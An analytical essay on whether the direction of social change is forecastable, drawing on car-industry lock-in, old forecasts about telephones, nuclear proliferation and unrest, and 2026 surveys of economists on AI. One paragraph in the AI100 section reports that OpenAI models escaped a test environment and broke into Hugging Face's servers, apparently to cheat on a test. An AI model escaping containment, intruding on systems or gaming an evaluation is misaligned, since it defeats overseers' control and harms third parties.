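The car industry followed a predictable pattern with unpredictable winners. Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001) draws on records of every company that sold cars to the American public between 1895 and 1966. The number of companies peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941, even though the car market grew strongly. Ford and General Motors made 38 per cent of the industry's output in 1911 and over 60 per cent in the 1920s. After 1930, those two and Chrysler made more than 80 per cent.

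*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, a study of tyre manufacturers, reports that the number of firms in a typical industry first rises and then falls. In his lecture slides *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, Klepper lists cars, tyres, penicillin and television as extreme cases of this pattern and lasers as an exception. A forecaster who had known this in 1909 could have predicted that most car companies would disappear, though the laser exception would have been a reason for some doubt.

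Klepper attributes the pattern to large firms' advantage in research. If engineers cut the cost of making each car by $10, a company that makes 100,000 cars a year saves $1 million, while one that makes 1,000 saves $10,000. The large company can therefore afford more research, which lowers its costs further and helps it grow.

Car companies lasted longer if they entered early, had experience in a related business, or had founders who had already run such a business or worked for another car maker. All three eventual giants traced their origins to companies that existed by 1904, but 219 companies had entered by then, so a forecaster would still have had many candidates. The advantage of entering early was also hard to see at first, because early and late entrants had similar survival rates until they were about seven years old.

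The industry's location was even harder to foresee. None of the 69 companies that entered between 1895 and 1900 started in Detroit. By 1915, 13 of the 15 leading makes came from companies in the Detroit area. Klepper argues that four of the most successful early companies happened to be there, and that their employees left to start others nearby. Of the 54 Detroit-area companies whose founders came from another car maker, 50 had founders from one in the same area.

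A family in Boston that wanted a cheap car had little reason to care which city it was made in, but the location mattered a great deal to anyone who owned land in Detroit, where the population grew from 305,000 in 1900 to 1,837,000 in 1930.

Winning didn't give the three companies permanent control. Klier reports in *From tail fins to hybrids* that they lost more than 40 percentage points of the American market between the mid-1950s and 2008. In the urn, a colour that has fallen far behind almost never recovers, but the urn's rule stays the same and no new colours enter, whereas real markets have foreign competitors and changing tastes.

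### When it is safe not to know the winner

A forecast averaged over the possible winners can hide large differences between them, as it did for employment under two AI companies. So not knowing who will win is harmless if the possible winners would use their position in the same way, but a serious problem otherwise.

The possible winners need to be alike only in ways that affect the outcome a forecaster is predicting. Arthur describes an island where people have just started to drive and can choose either side of the road. Once enough drivers use one side, everyone else will follow. Nobody can predict which side they will settle on, but a forecaster can still predict that head-on collisions will become rarer.

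Steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the first cars. Someone in 1895 could have predicted that cars would let people live further from work, whichever engine won. But she would have needed to know the winner to predict how much oil the United States would burn.

How companies behave during the race can be a poor guide to how they would behave after winning, because a company that has locked in its customers no longer faces the competition that made it act like its rivals. But the race also removes companies that are badly run or that customers dislike, so the last two or three may have more in common than the hundreds that entered.

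In a hypothetical market, several companies sell AI translation of the same quality, and a publisher can switch between them in an afternoon. One company gets 80 per cent of sales because a popular phone comes with its app. If it raised its prices by a third or refused to translate violent novels, many of its customers would leave. If demand for human translators would fall by 40 per cent with this company leading the market and by 39 per cent with its closest rival leading, the forecast must be a fall of between 39 and 40 per cent, whatever each company's chance of leading. A forecaster of translators' jobs therefore doesn't have to predict which company will win, even though the outcome matters a great deal to the company's shareholders.

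Suppose companies A and B are competing to control an AI assistant that manages people's work, messages and payments. So many businesses have built their services around it that a customer would need years to leave. A would let people use it for anything legal, whereas B would forbid them to organise strikes or political campaigns with it. Membership of campaign groups would rise by 8 per cent if A won and fall by 6 per cent if B did. If each is equally likely to win, averaging the two outcomes gives a forecast of a 1 per cent rise, which is far from what would happen under either company.

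That forecast could also change after a single customer's choice, even if nobody learned anything new about politics or what either company wanted. If customers chose between the assistants according to the squared urn rule, the company the first customer chose would have an 88 per cent chance of winning. The forecast would become a rise of 6.3 per cent if she chose A, or a fall of 4.3 per cent if she chose B.

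The same forecaster might still be able to predict how the assistant would affect accountants' jobs, if both companies would sell it to the same firms for the same work.

The law can also change how much the winner matters. If it required both companies to let customers move all their data and services to a rival within a day, campaigners could leave B for A, and B's ban would have much less effect. If the government instead set the rules on political use itself, it would matter less which company won and more who was in government.

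Without such a law, the forecaster can publish a conditional forecast for each company instead of an average. A government could use these forecasts to decide whether to act while neither company has much of a lead. As in Arthur's model, a small subsidy or a modest rule might change which company wins at that stage, but would probably achieve very little once most people depended on B's assistant.

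## How past forecasts of social change turned out

Averaging, competition and lock-in may each make the direction of social change predictable even when the actors are not. To find out how often people have predicted that direction correctly, we have to look at old forecasts, but the ones people still quote are a poor sample because they tend to be either brilliantly right or absurdly wrong. If 1,000 people each guessed the direction of ten social changes by tossing a coin, about one would get all ten right, and people would still quote that person's forecasts.

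A researcher can reduce this problem by collecting every forecast she can find on one subject, or by scoring a list fixed in advance. Scoring each forecast's direction, size, date and actor separately also helps.

### The telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared what people had predicted about the telephone between 1876 and 1940 with what happened.

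In 1878, telephones often came in pairs, joined by a private wire between, say, a factory and its owner's house. In a letter to investors in London that March, Alexander Graham Bell imagined a network of cables under the streets, with branch wires to houses and shops, a central office that could connect any two of them, and eventually lines between cities. All of this came, but slowly. Nobody could telephone San Francisco from New York until 1915, and it took until the mid-1940s for half of American households to have a telephone.

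Such delays happen partly because people have to change their habits as well as their equipment. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews reports that researchers who study everyday habits expect people to adopt a technology more slowly than a simple comparison with the old one would suggest.

William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. His comparison proved right, although people still quote it as a great blunder. British households took up the telephone much more slowly than American ones, and half of them had one only in the 1970s. Messenger boys can't explain a delay that long. The Post Office, which ran the telegraph and later most of the telephone system, had little reason to hurry, so Preece's own employer probably contributed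 to the delay.

The telephone's effects on society were harder to foresee than the telephone network itself. H. G. Wells was largely right when he predicted in *Anticipations* (1901) that faster transport and the telephone would let people spread out from the big cities. He thought a Londoner in 2000 might be able to live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. But John Carty, the chief engineer of the American telephone company AT&T, argued that the telephone had also made skyscrapers possible, because without it messengers would have needed so many lifts that little room would have been left for offices.

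The telephone helped some people leave the city centre and concentrated others there. Pool found opposite effects like these wherever he looked. A head office could leave more decisions to its branches, because they could ring up when something went wrong, or it could use the telephone to supervise them all day. Someone who had foreseen every use of the telephone would still have had to estimate which of two opposite effects was larger. Forecasting AI's effect on wages involves the same difficulty.

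Other forecasts failed outright. Carty hoped that a world telephone system would join all peoples in one brotherhood. Many people expected the telephone to bring concerts and news into the home. A company in Budapest sold such a service from 1893, but in most places radio did this instead. Telephone companies overlooked one of the telephone's most popular uses. According to the sociologist Claude Fischer's *America Calling* (1992), they spent decades promoting it for business and errands, and began to encourage friendly chats only in the 1920s.

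Pool argues that some forecasters did better because they combined knowledge of the technology with analysis of the market. Bell and his business partners asked what people would pay for, and a telephone that can reach a thousand others is worth much more than one that can reach a single factory. An engineer who ignored customers could easily have expected private wires to remain the main use, and a social critic who knew nothing about switchboards could not have known that a network was possible.

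That is a sensible explanation, but Bell and his partners also owned the company, so when he predicted a central office he was also planning to build one. His success is weak evidence that an outsider could have foreseen the network without knowing who would build it. Better evidence is that Western Union, the telegraph company, also entered the telephone business in the 1870s, using equipment designed by Gray and Thomas Edison. If Bell had failed, somebody else would probably have connected the same houses.

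### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Such a list is useful because the failed predictions stay on record with the successful ones. It includes pocket telephones, home computers and automated banking, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

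In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. About half had arrived by then. The figure was about 80 per cent in computers and communications and below 50 per cent in the other fields. If "very likely" meant a probability of 0.8, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and communications but far too confident about the other fields.

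Albright attributes the difference to long, steady trends. The cost of computing and communication fell for decades, so a forecaster could ask what people would do with computers once they were a thousand times cheaper. Hibernation had no similar trend. As Popper would point out, the trend in computing and communication might have stopped in 1975, but forecasters were still better off with a trend that might stop than with none.

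The scores also depend on how broad each item is. Kahn and Wiener's list treats many different uses of lasers as a single item, which could hardly fail, while another item, an artificial moon to light up the night, is a single specific outcome. A field with more broad items would score better even if its forecasters knew no more than those in other fields.

Most of the list concerns inventions, and someone can correctly forecast an invention without knowing whether it will do good or harm. Andrews quotes a study of a computer system that a hospital introduced to reduce medical errors. Significantly more patients died after it arrived, because it didn't work as expected in real conditions.

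Kahn and Wiener also described a scenario, rather than a firm prediction, of a leisure-oriented America in which people would work about 1,100 hours a year, with a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday. In 2000, the average employed American worked about 1,800 hours, only slightly fewer than in the late 1960s. Kahn and Wiener had foreseen much of the office equipment of 2000, but this gave them little help in forecasting working hours.

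### The bomb and its spread

Telephones and computers spread through millions of customers, but what happened with nuclear weapons depended on a few governments. Averaging over many people's choices could not have helped anyone predict it.

On 11 June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, seven scientists on the American bomb project in Chicago signed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly through secrecy, because the basic facts were widely known and Soviet physicists were good enough to repeat the American work within a few years. They predicted that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead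 and eight or ten to draw level.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb just over four years later. The forecast of when this would happen was very good, especially since General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years. Without designs stolen by spies, they might have taken a year or two longer. The forecast of when the Soviets would reach parity was much worse. In 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 200, and the Soviet stockpile didn't catch up until the late 1970s.

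The Franck Report's forecast of a nuclear arms race didn't depend on who would govern the United States or the Soviet Union. Harry Truman had been president for two months, but an arms race would probably have followed under most of the people who might have had his job, because neither side could safely let the other be the only one with the bomb. This is Dafoe's argument about railways applied to two states. The scientists still thought that leaders had choices. They wrote the report to persuade the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, since they thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an arms control agreement. Nobody can check whether a demonstration on a desert island would have changed Stalin's mind, but it seems doubtful because he had started a bomb project during the war.

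The Franck Report is famous partly because its forecast came true. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, told an American audience that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years at most. He meant by accident or in war, not in tests, and neither happened. Someone who studies only the Franck Report will think scientists foresaw the nuclear age better than they did.

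A third forecast concerned the number of nuclear states. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which called its 1974 test peaceful. There are nine today. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf found that most forecasters had expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did.

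The obvious explanation is that the forecast of nuclear proliferation was sound, but governments acted to prevent what it predicted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The United States protected allies such as West Germany, so they had less need for nuclear weapons of their own. In the 1970s it also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programmes.

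But the forecast may never have been sound. Sweden had the skills to build a bomb and gave up the idea in the 1960s after a long domestic debate. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that few leaders ever want the bomb badly enough to build it. The ones who do, he says, fear a particular enemy and are also very confident that their nation can stand up to it. If he is right, Kennedy's advisers were wrong to assume that countries able to build a bomb would do so.

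A rough calculation shows how much the low number of nuclear states can tell us. Suppose someone thought in 1963 that the warning was equally likely to be sound or exaggerated. If it was sound, there would be few nuclear states by 1975 only if policy worked, and she gave that a 0.4 chance. If it was exaggerated, the chance of seeing few was 0.9. On learning that there were few, she should lower her probability that the warning was sound from 0.5 to

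0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31.

The outcome counts against the warning but doesn't refute it. Learning more would require looking at why individual countries stopped, and the countries that policy affected most may be the hardest to find. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions works mainly on countries that never start a nuclear weapons programme, so the cases where governments impose sanctions make the policy look less effective than it is.

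Policy therefore seems to have stopped some countries from building nuclear weapons, though others wouldn't have built them anyway. The number of nuclear states still rose. Kennedy's warning was also about what would happen if efforts to prevent the spread failed. They succeeded at least in part, so the low number of nuclear states isn't a fair test of his forecast.

### Experts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for their predictions in advance and scored all of them, so his results did not depend on which forecasts people remembered. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

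Most of those forecasts covered a few years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts concerned two things that rarely change, state borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but specialists were no better than generalists at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster for borders than for nuclear proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead.

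An invented example shows what a specialist can add when events are rare. Suppose two of 30 countries will build a bomb in the next 25 years. A forecaster who knows only this base rate gives each country a probability of 2/30, or about 0.07. A specialist gives 0.4 to five countries, including the two that will build one, and 0.02 to the other 25. Each forecaster's error is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the country built a bomb, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the 30 countries. The base-rate forecaster's error is 0.062 and the specialist's is 0.040, about a third lower.

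Yet the base-rate forecaster expects exactly two new nuclear states, while the specialist's probabilities add up to 2.5. The specialist's only advantage is in predicting which countries they will be. A diplomat deciding which country to visit would need her forecast, but the base rate would be enough for someone who only wanted to know how many countries would have the bomb.

The result also depended heavily on luck. Even over 25 years, there were so few events to score that a single one could have changed it. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

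Tetlock's study also covers only questions that people thought to ask in 1988 and 1997. He chose variables that change slowly to give forecasters what he considered a reasonable chance of success. A new technology that changes a society within ten years would be harder to forecast.

### Unrest in the 2010s

In a letter published in *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might come around 2020. He also pointed to stagnant wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees, and public debt.

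In the model behind this forecast, Turchin multiplies three quantities to get the Political Stress Indicator. The first is how ready ordinary people are to protest, which increases when wages fall behind the economy and there are many people in their twenties. The second is competition among elites, which increases when more people want powerful positions than there are positions. The third is the weakness of the state, measured by its debt and by how little people trust it. Because he multiplies them, moderate increases in all three produce a large increase in the index. If they rise by 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the index almost doubles, because 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.98.

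In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020), Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against an archive that counts political events in many countries. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other large western European countries. Someone who had expected the relative calm of the 1990s and 2000s to continue would have been wrong.

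Many historians were unimpressed by Turchin. In Graeme Wood's article *The Next Decade Could Be Even Worse* (The Atlantic, 2020), the historian Jo Guldi said that some of her colleagues regard him the way astronomers regard Nostradamus. The comparison is unfair, because Turchin published a dated forecast and then compared it with data, but there are better objections.

The peaks at 50-year intervals are only three cases, and Turchin's records, which go back to 1780, show no similar peak around 1820. Counts of riots also depend on what newspapers choose to report. More importantly, the forecast had no comparison case. *The Age of Mass Protests* (Brannen, Haig and Schmidt, 2020) estimates that mass protests grew by an average of 11.5 per cent a year worldwide between 2009 and 2019, a rate that would almost triple them in ten years. They rose in every region, including in countries whose wages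 and universities were very different from America's. Something else, such as smartphones or the financial crisis, might have caused much of the increase in the West too.

Turchin got the direction and the decade right, but his explanation has less support than his forecast. He didn't predict the number of riots, name Donald Trump, or foresee that a police officer would kill George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 and set off some of the largest protests in American history. Under his theory, he didn't need to foresee particular people or events, because another trigger would have had the same effect. Testing this would require finding countries that had high political stress but no trigger, which is difficult because people rarely document the absence of riots.

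### Ten years of forecasts about AI

Every five years, a new panel of experts assesses AI for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first panel (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) considered how AI might change a typical North American city. A third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Forecasts for 2030 cannot be fully judged yet, but ten of the fourteen years between the first report and 2030 have passed.

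The 2016 panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term and to create new kinds of jobs. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the new panel cites an estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming. The estimate put their employment in June 2026 at 19 per cent below what it would have been had it kept pace with that of people the same age in less affected jobs. But an Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people in such occupations without higher unemployment, and Danish research found no effect on earnings or hours.

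These mixed results fit the 2016 forecast fairly well, but almost any mixture would have, because the panel gave no number of jobs and no date for the end of the near term. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, adds that the new panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* reported that the 2016 panel also thought it was not too soon to debate how to share the gains of an economy dominated by AI. This was advice rather than a forecast, so the lack of measurable gains doesn't refute it.

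Stone and colleagues expected people to own fewer cars and live further from work once cars could drive themselves. AI100's summary of their report also mentions drones, self-driving trucks and robots that climb stairs to deliver shopping. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but most households still own a car and do not have their shopping delivered by robots. These forecasts could still come true by 2030, although where people live would have to change very quickly.

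The 2016 panel was least successful at foreseeing which kinds of work AI would change first. One of the new panel's twelve main findings, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. Another is that AI has ended the assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence.

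The damage from this is hard to measure, but some of it can be counted in dollars. Infobae reports that Americans lost almost 21 billion dollars to internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, and that the new panel blames AI for much of the increase. The increase was about 4.3 billion dollars, which is the most AI could have added to that year's losses unless losses would otherwise have fallen.

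Popper's argument about future knowledge applies to the first report, which came out a year before researchers at Google published, in 2017, the design that today's chatbots use. To foresee that design, the panel would have had to come close to inventing it. But the second panel, in 2021, already knew the design and still underestimated it. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, that panel doubted that AI would develop common-sense reasoning, and later chatbots proved it wrong. Wooldridge told journalists that nobody had foreseen how successful language models would be.

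In their 2016 report, Stone and colleagues also found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with long-term goals of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently trying to cheat on the test. The incident doesn't show that the models had long-term goals, and ten years may no longer count as "soon". Still, it would have surprised a city planner who relied on the report.

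The choice of subject also limited what the first panel could foresee. Its eight topics ranged from health care to entertainment but did not include war, and the new panel describes military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts. The first panel also could not have named all of today's leading companies, because in September 2016 OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic didn't exist. Smith reports that a small number of American and Chinese actors now dominate the development of the most advanced AI.

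Comparing the reports may exaggerate how badly the first panel did. A new panel limited to twelve findings will naturally choose what changed most and probably leave out what stayed the same, such as teachers still teaching in classrooms.

### Direction, size, date and actor

Several of the forecasts in the table below got the direction of change right, but the predicted sizes were all too large. This may be partly because people are unlikely to remember forecasts of small changes, such as slightly shorter working hours or two more nuclear states. In the table, "none" means that the forecast didn't include that detail. For Kahn and Wiener's inventions, the direction column gives the share that arrived by 2000.

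| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1878: a telephone network | Right | None | None | Bell's own company helped to build it |
| Preece, 1879: less demand for telephones in Britain | Right | None | None | His employer may have helped to cause it |
| Wells, 1901: people spread out from cities | Right, though offices also became more concentrated | Too large for most commuters | Broadly right | None |
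| Carty: telephones bring world brotherhood | Wrong | None | None | None |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: computers and communications | About 80% | Mostly none | Included in the score | None |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: other fields | Under 50% | Mostly none | Included in the score | None |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: the leisure scenario | Barely right | Far too large | Missed | None |
| Franck Report, 1945: a nuclear arms race | Right | None | Right for the first Soviet bomb, over 20 years early for parity | Right about the Soviet Union |
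| Snow, 1960: nuclear bombs go off | Wrong | None | Wrong | None |
| Kennedy, 1963: many more nuclear states unless policy succeeds | Right | Far too large | Too early | None |
| Tetlock's specialists, 1988 and 1997: new nuclear states | Better than generalists | Not scored | Periods of 5 to 25 years | Better than generalists |
| Tetlock's specialists, 1988 and 1997: new borders | No better than generalists | Not scored | Periods of 5 to 25 years | No better than generalists |
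| Turchin, 2010: growing instability | Right, but protests rose worldwide | None | Right | None |
| Stone and colleagues, 2016: tasks change before jobs | Mixed evidence so far | None | Too vague to judge | None |
| Stone and colleagues, 2016: fewer cars, longer journeys to work | Not yet visible | None | Open until 2030 | None |
| Stone and colleagues, 2016: no imminent threat from AI | Disputed | None | Too vague to judge | None |

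## Surveys and economic models that leave the developers out

Kahn and Wiener foresaw much of the office equipment of 2000, but not how many hours people would spend using it. Most AI forecasters still focus on the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, found that most methods predict what AI systems will be able to do, and that fewer predict how widely people will use them or how society will change. The review covers the main methods, including surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets and extrapolations from the growth of computing power. However, it isn't a systematic search of the literature, and language models drafted most of it under the researchers' direction.

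Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a system with some new ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people start using it widely in products and everyday work. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or relations between countries. For example, a system might read X-rays as well as a radiologist in 2027, reach most hospitals in 2033, and shorten waiting lists only once hospitals had reorganised their staff around it.

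The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median date for an even chance of the full automation of labour was 2116. Slow adoption might explain some of that 69-year gap. The wording of the questions probably explains a lot of it too, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

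Someone who knew all these dates might still not know which direction society would change in. As in the earlier wage model, better AI could both create more work and replace more people, and a graph of AI's abilities can't show which effect will be larger.

### What economists expect AI to do

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts about the American economy from 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public. They responded between October 2025 and February 2026, and the questionnaire took eight hours on average.

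The Forecasting Research Institute led the study, and its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the 69 economists who took part as "leading". Most had published on AI, growth or technology, but only two came from the group of famous economists the researchers invited. About 3 per cent of all the economists and AI experts they contacted finished the questionnaire. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but they couldn't adjust for the traits that made some people willing to spend eight hours thinking about AI.

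The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
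- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios left open how many people would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate scenario 47.4 per cent and the rapid scenario 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving 45.0 per cent to slow progress and 12.6 per cent to rapid. The public gave rapid progress 18.1 per cent. The AI experts, who included both company staff and policy researchers, gave moderate or rapid progress 62 per cent, close to the economists' 61.4 per cent.

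Some of these probabilities may already be out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That is close to the programming ability described in the slow scenario, and it came more than four years early. However, METR didn't require the system to be as reliable as a person, and it didn't test household chores.

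The table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Expected" means they used their own views about how fast AI will progress, and "rapid" means they assumed the rapid scenario. Growth is the yearly average over five years. The labour force includes people who have work and people who are looking for it.

| | Recent figure | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
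| Growth of GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that an extra percentage point of growth under the rapid forecast would make the American economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than under the expected one. Yet all three rapid forecasts have precedents. The richest tenth last held 80 per cent of American wealth in 1939, and fewer than 60 per cent of adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs.

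The economists expected such modest changes partly because businesses took decades to benefit from electricity and computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. AI experts expected more growth in the rapid scenario, 5.3 per cent a year by 2050, and superforecasters expected 4.0 per cent.

As the table shows, all the groups thought faster AI progress would raise growth, increase inequality and reduce the share of adults in the labour force. But they disagreed about care and service workers, who made up about 46 per cent of the labour force in 2025. Under rapid progress, economists expected this share to rise to 57.1 per cent by 2050 and AI experts to 49.8 per cent, while the public expected it to fall to 42.0 per cent. A government deciding whether to train more carers would get opposite answers from the economists and the public.

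Karger and colleagues also estimate how much of the fall in the labour force AI would cause by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one. Economists expected 59.2 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 55.0 per cent if it was rapid. The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the researchers round to 10 million.

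That comparison case looks doubtful. The US Congressional Budget Office, whose economists study demographic change, expects about 62 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. Either the respondents thought that even slow AI would push many people out of work, or they were too pessimistic about ageing. In the first case, AI's total effect would be larger than 4.2 points.

The study also suggests that government policy could affect the share of adults in the labour force more than the speed of AI progress does. The economists estimated how several policies would each change that share in 2030, compared with having none of them. Under rapid progress, they thought a universal basic income of 1,000 dollars a month would lower it by 2 percentage points and a programme guaranteeing everyone a job would raise it by 2, a difference of about 4 points. Going from slow to rapid AI progress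 lowered their 2030 forecast by only about 2.4 points.

With no policy, the median forecast for labour force participation under rapid progress was 60 per cent. The job guarantee would raise that to about 62 per cent, the same as in early 2026. So someone who forecasts a fall in participation is also forecasting that the government won't guarantee jobs. That was a safe assumption for 2026, because the economists gave such a programme less than a 1 per cent chance of becoming law that year, but it is less safe for 2050.

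### Uncertainty within and between scenarios

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that people disagree about whether AI will transform the economy mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, rather than about economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for a low, a middle and a high forecast, with a 10 per cent chance that the true value would be below the low one and a 10 per cent chance that it would be above the high one. They turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, combined the distributions and divided the variance of the result into four parts.

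Here are the parts for economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. They don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Within scenarios** | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.9% |
| **Between scenarios** | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

The 5.1 per cent is the share of the combined uncertainty that would disappear, on average, if we learned whether AI progress had been rapid. It is calculated like the actor share of variance, but with scenarios in place of actors. Most of the 5.1 per cent comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen, so it isn't a share of the disagreement between them.

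Disagreement makes up only about 16.4 per cent of the total. Of that, 16.1 points come from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and 0.3 points come from economists giving rapid progress different probabilities. So Cunningham's explanation doesn't fit these economists, who disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

The method could have produced the opposite result. Karger and colleagues imagine two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 and 2.4 per cent. Both are quite sure of their growth figures, with a spread of less than one point, and 89 per cent of the variance in this example lies between the scenarios.

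The real economists' average growth forecasts with and without rapid progress are only about one point apart, while their combined forecast has a spread of 1.4 points without rapid progress and 2.0 points with it. They would therefore learn little about growth from finding out which scenario came true.

The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios in this calculation because they collected low and high forecasts only for rapid progress and for the economists' overall expectations. As a result, someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects moderate progress may seem to disagree only about economics, even though they disagree about AI. The effect is probably small, because economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were 2.0 and 2.6 per cent.

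Two people could also read "rapid" differently, with one imagining excellent software and clumsy robots and the other imagining both working perfectly. Karger and colleagues read the written explanations and concluded that this wasn't a big problem, because most people who departed from the scenario made the same assumption, that software would progress faster than robotics.

Better evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers who answer questions about AI every month. In February 2026 they answered a shorter version of the questionnaire. They considered rapid progress more likely than the original respondents had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

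The variance in these forecasts doesn't measure how uncertain the world is. If all 69 economists had been certain that growth would be exactly 2.5 per cent, the total variance would have been zero, and they could still have been wrong. They might also share a bias. The questionnaire displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept forecasts too close to it.

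The scenarios also didn't specify which company or country would lead. A respondent who thought growth would depend heavily on the leader could account for this only by giving a wider range. That uncertainty would then be part of the 78.7 per cent, along with uncertainty about wars, recessions and everything else. The study therefore doesn't show whether economists think the leader matters a lot or not at all.

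### How an economic model makes a forecast

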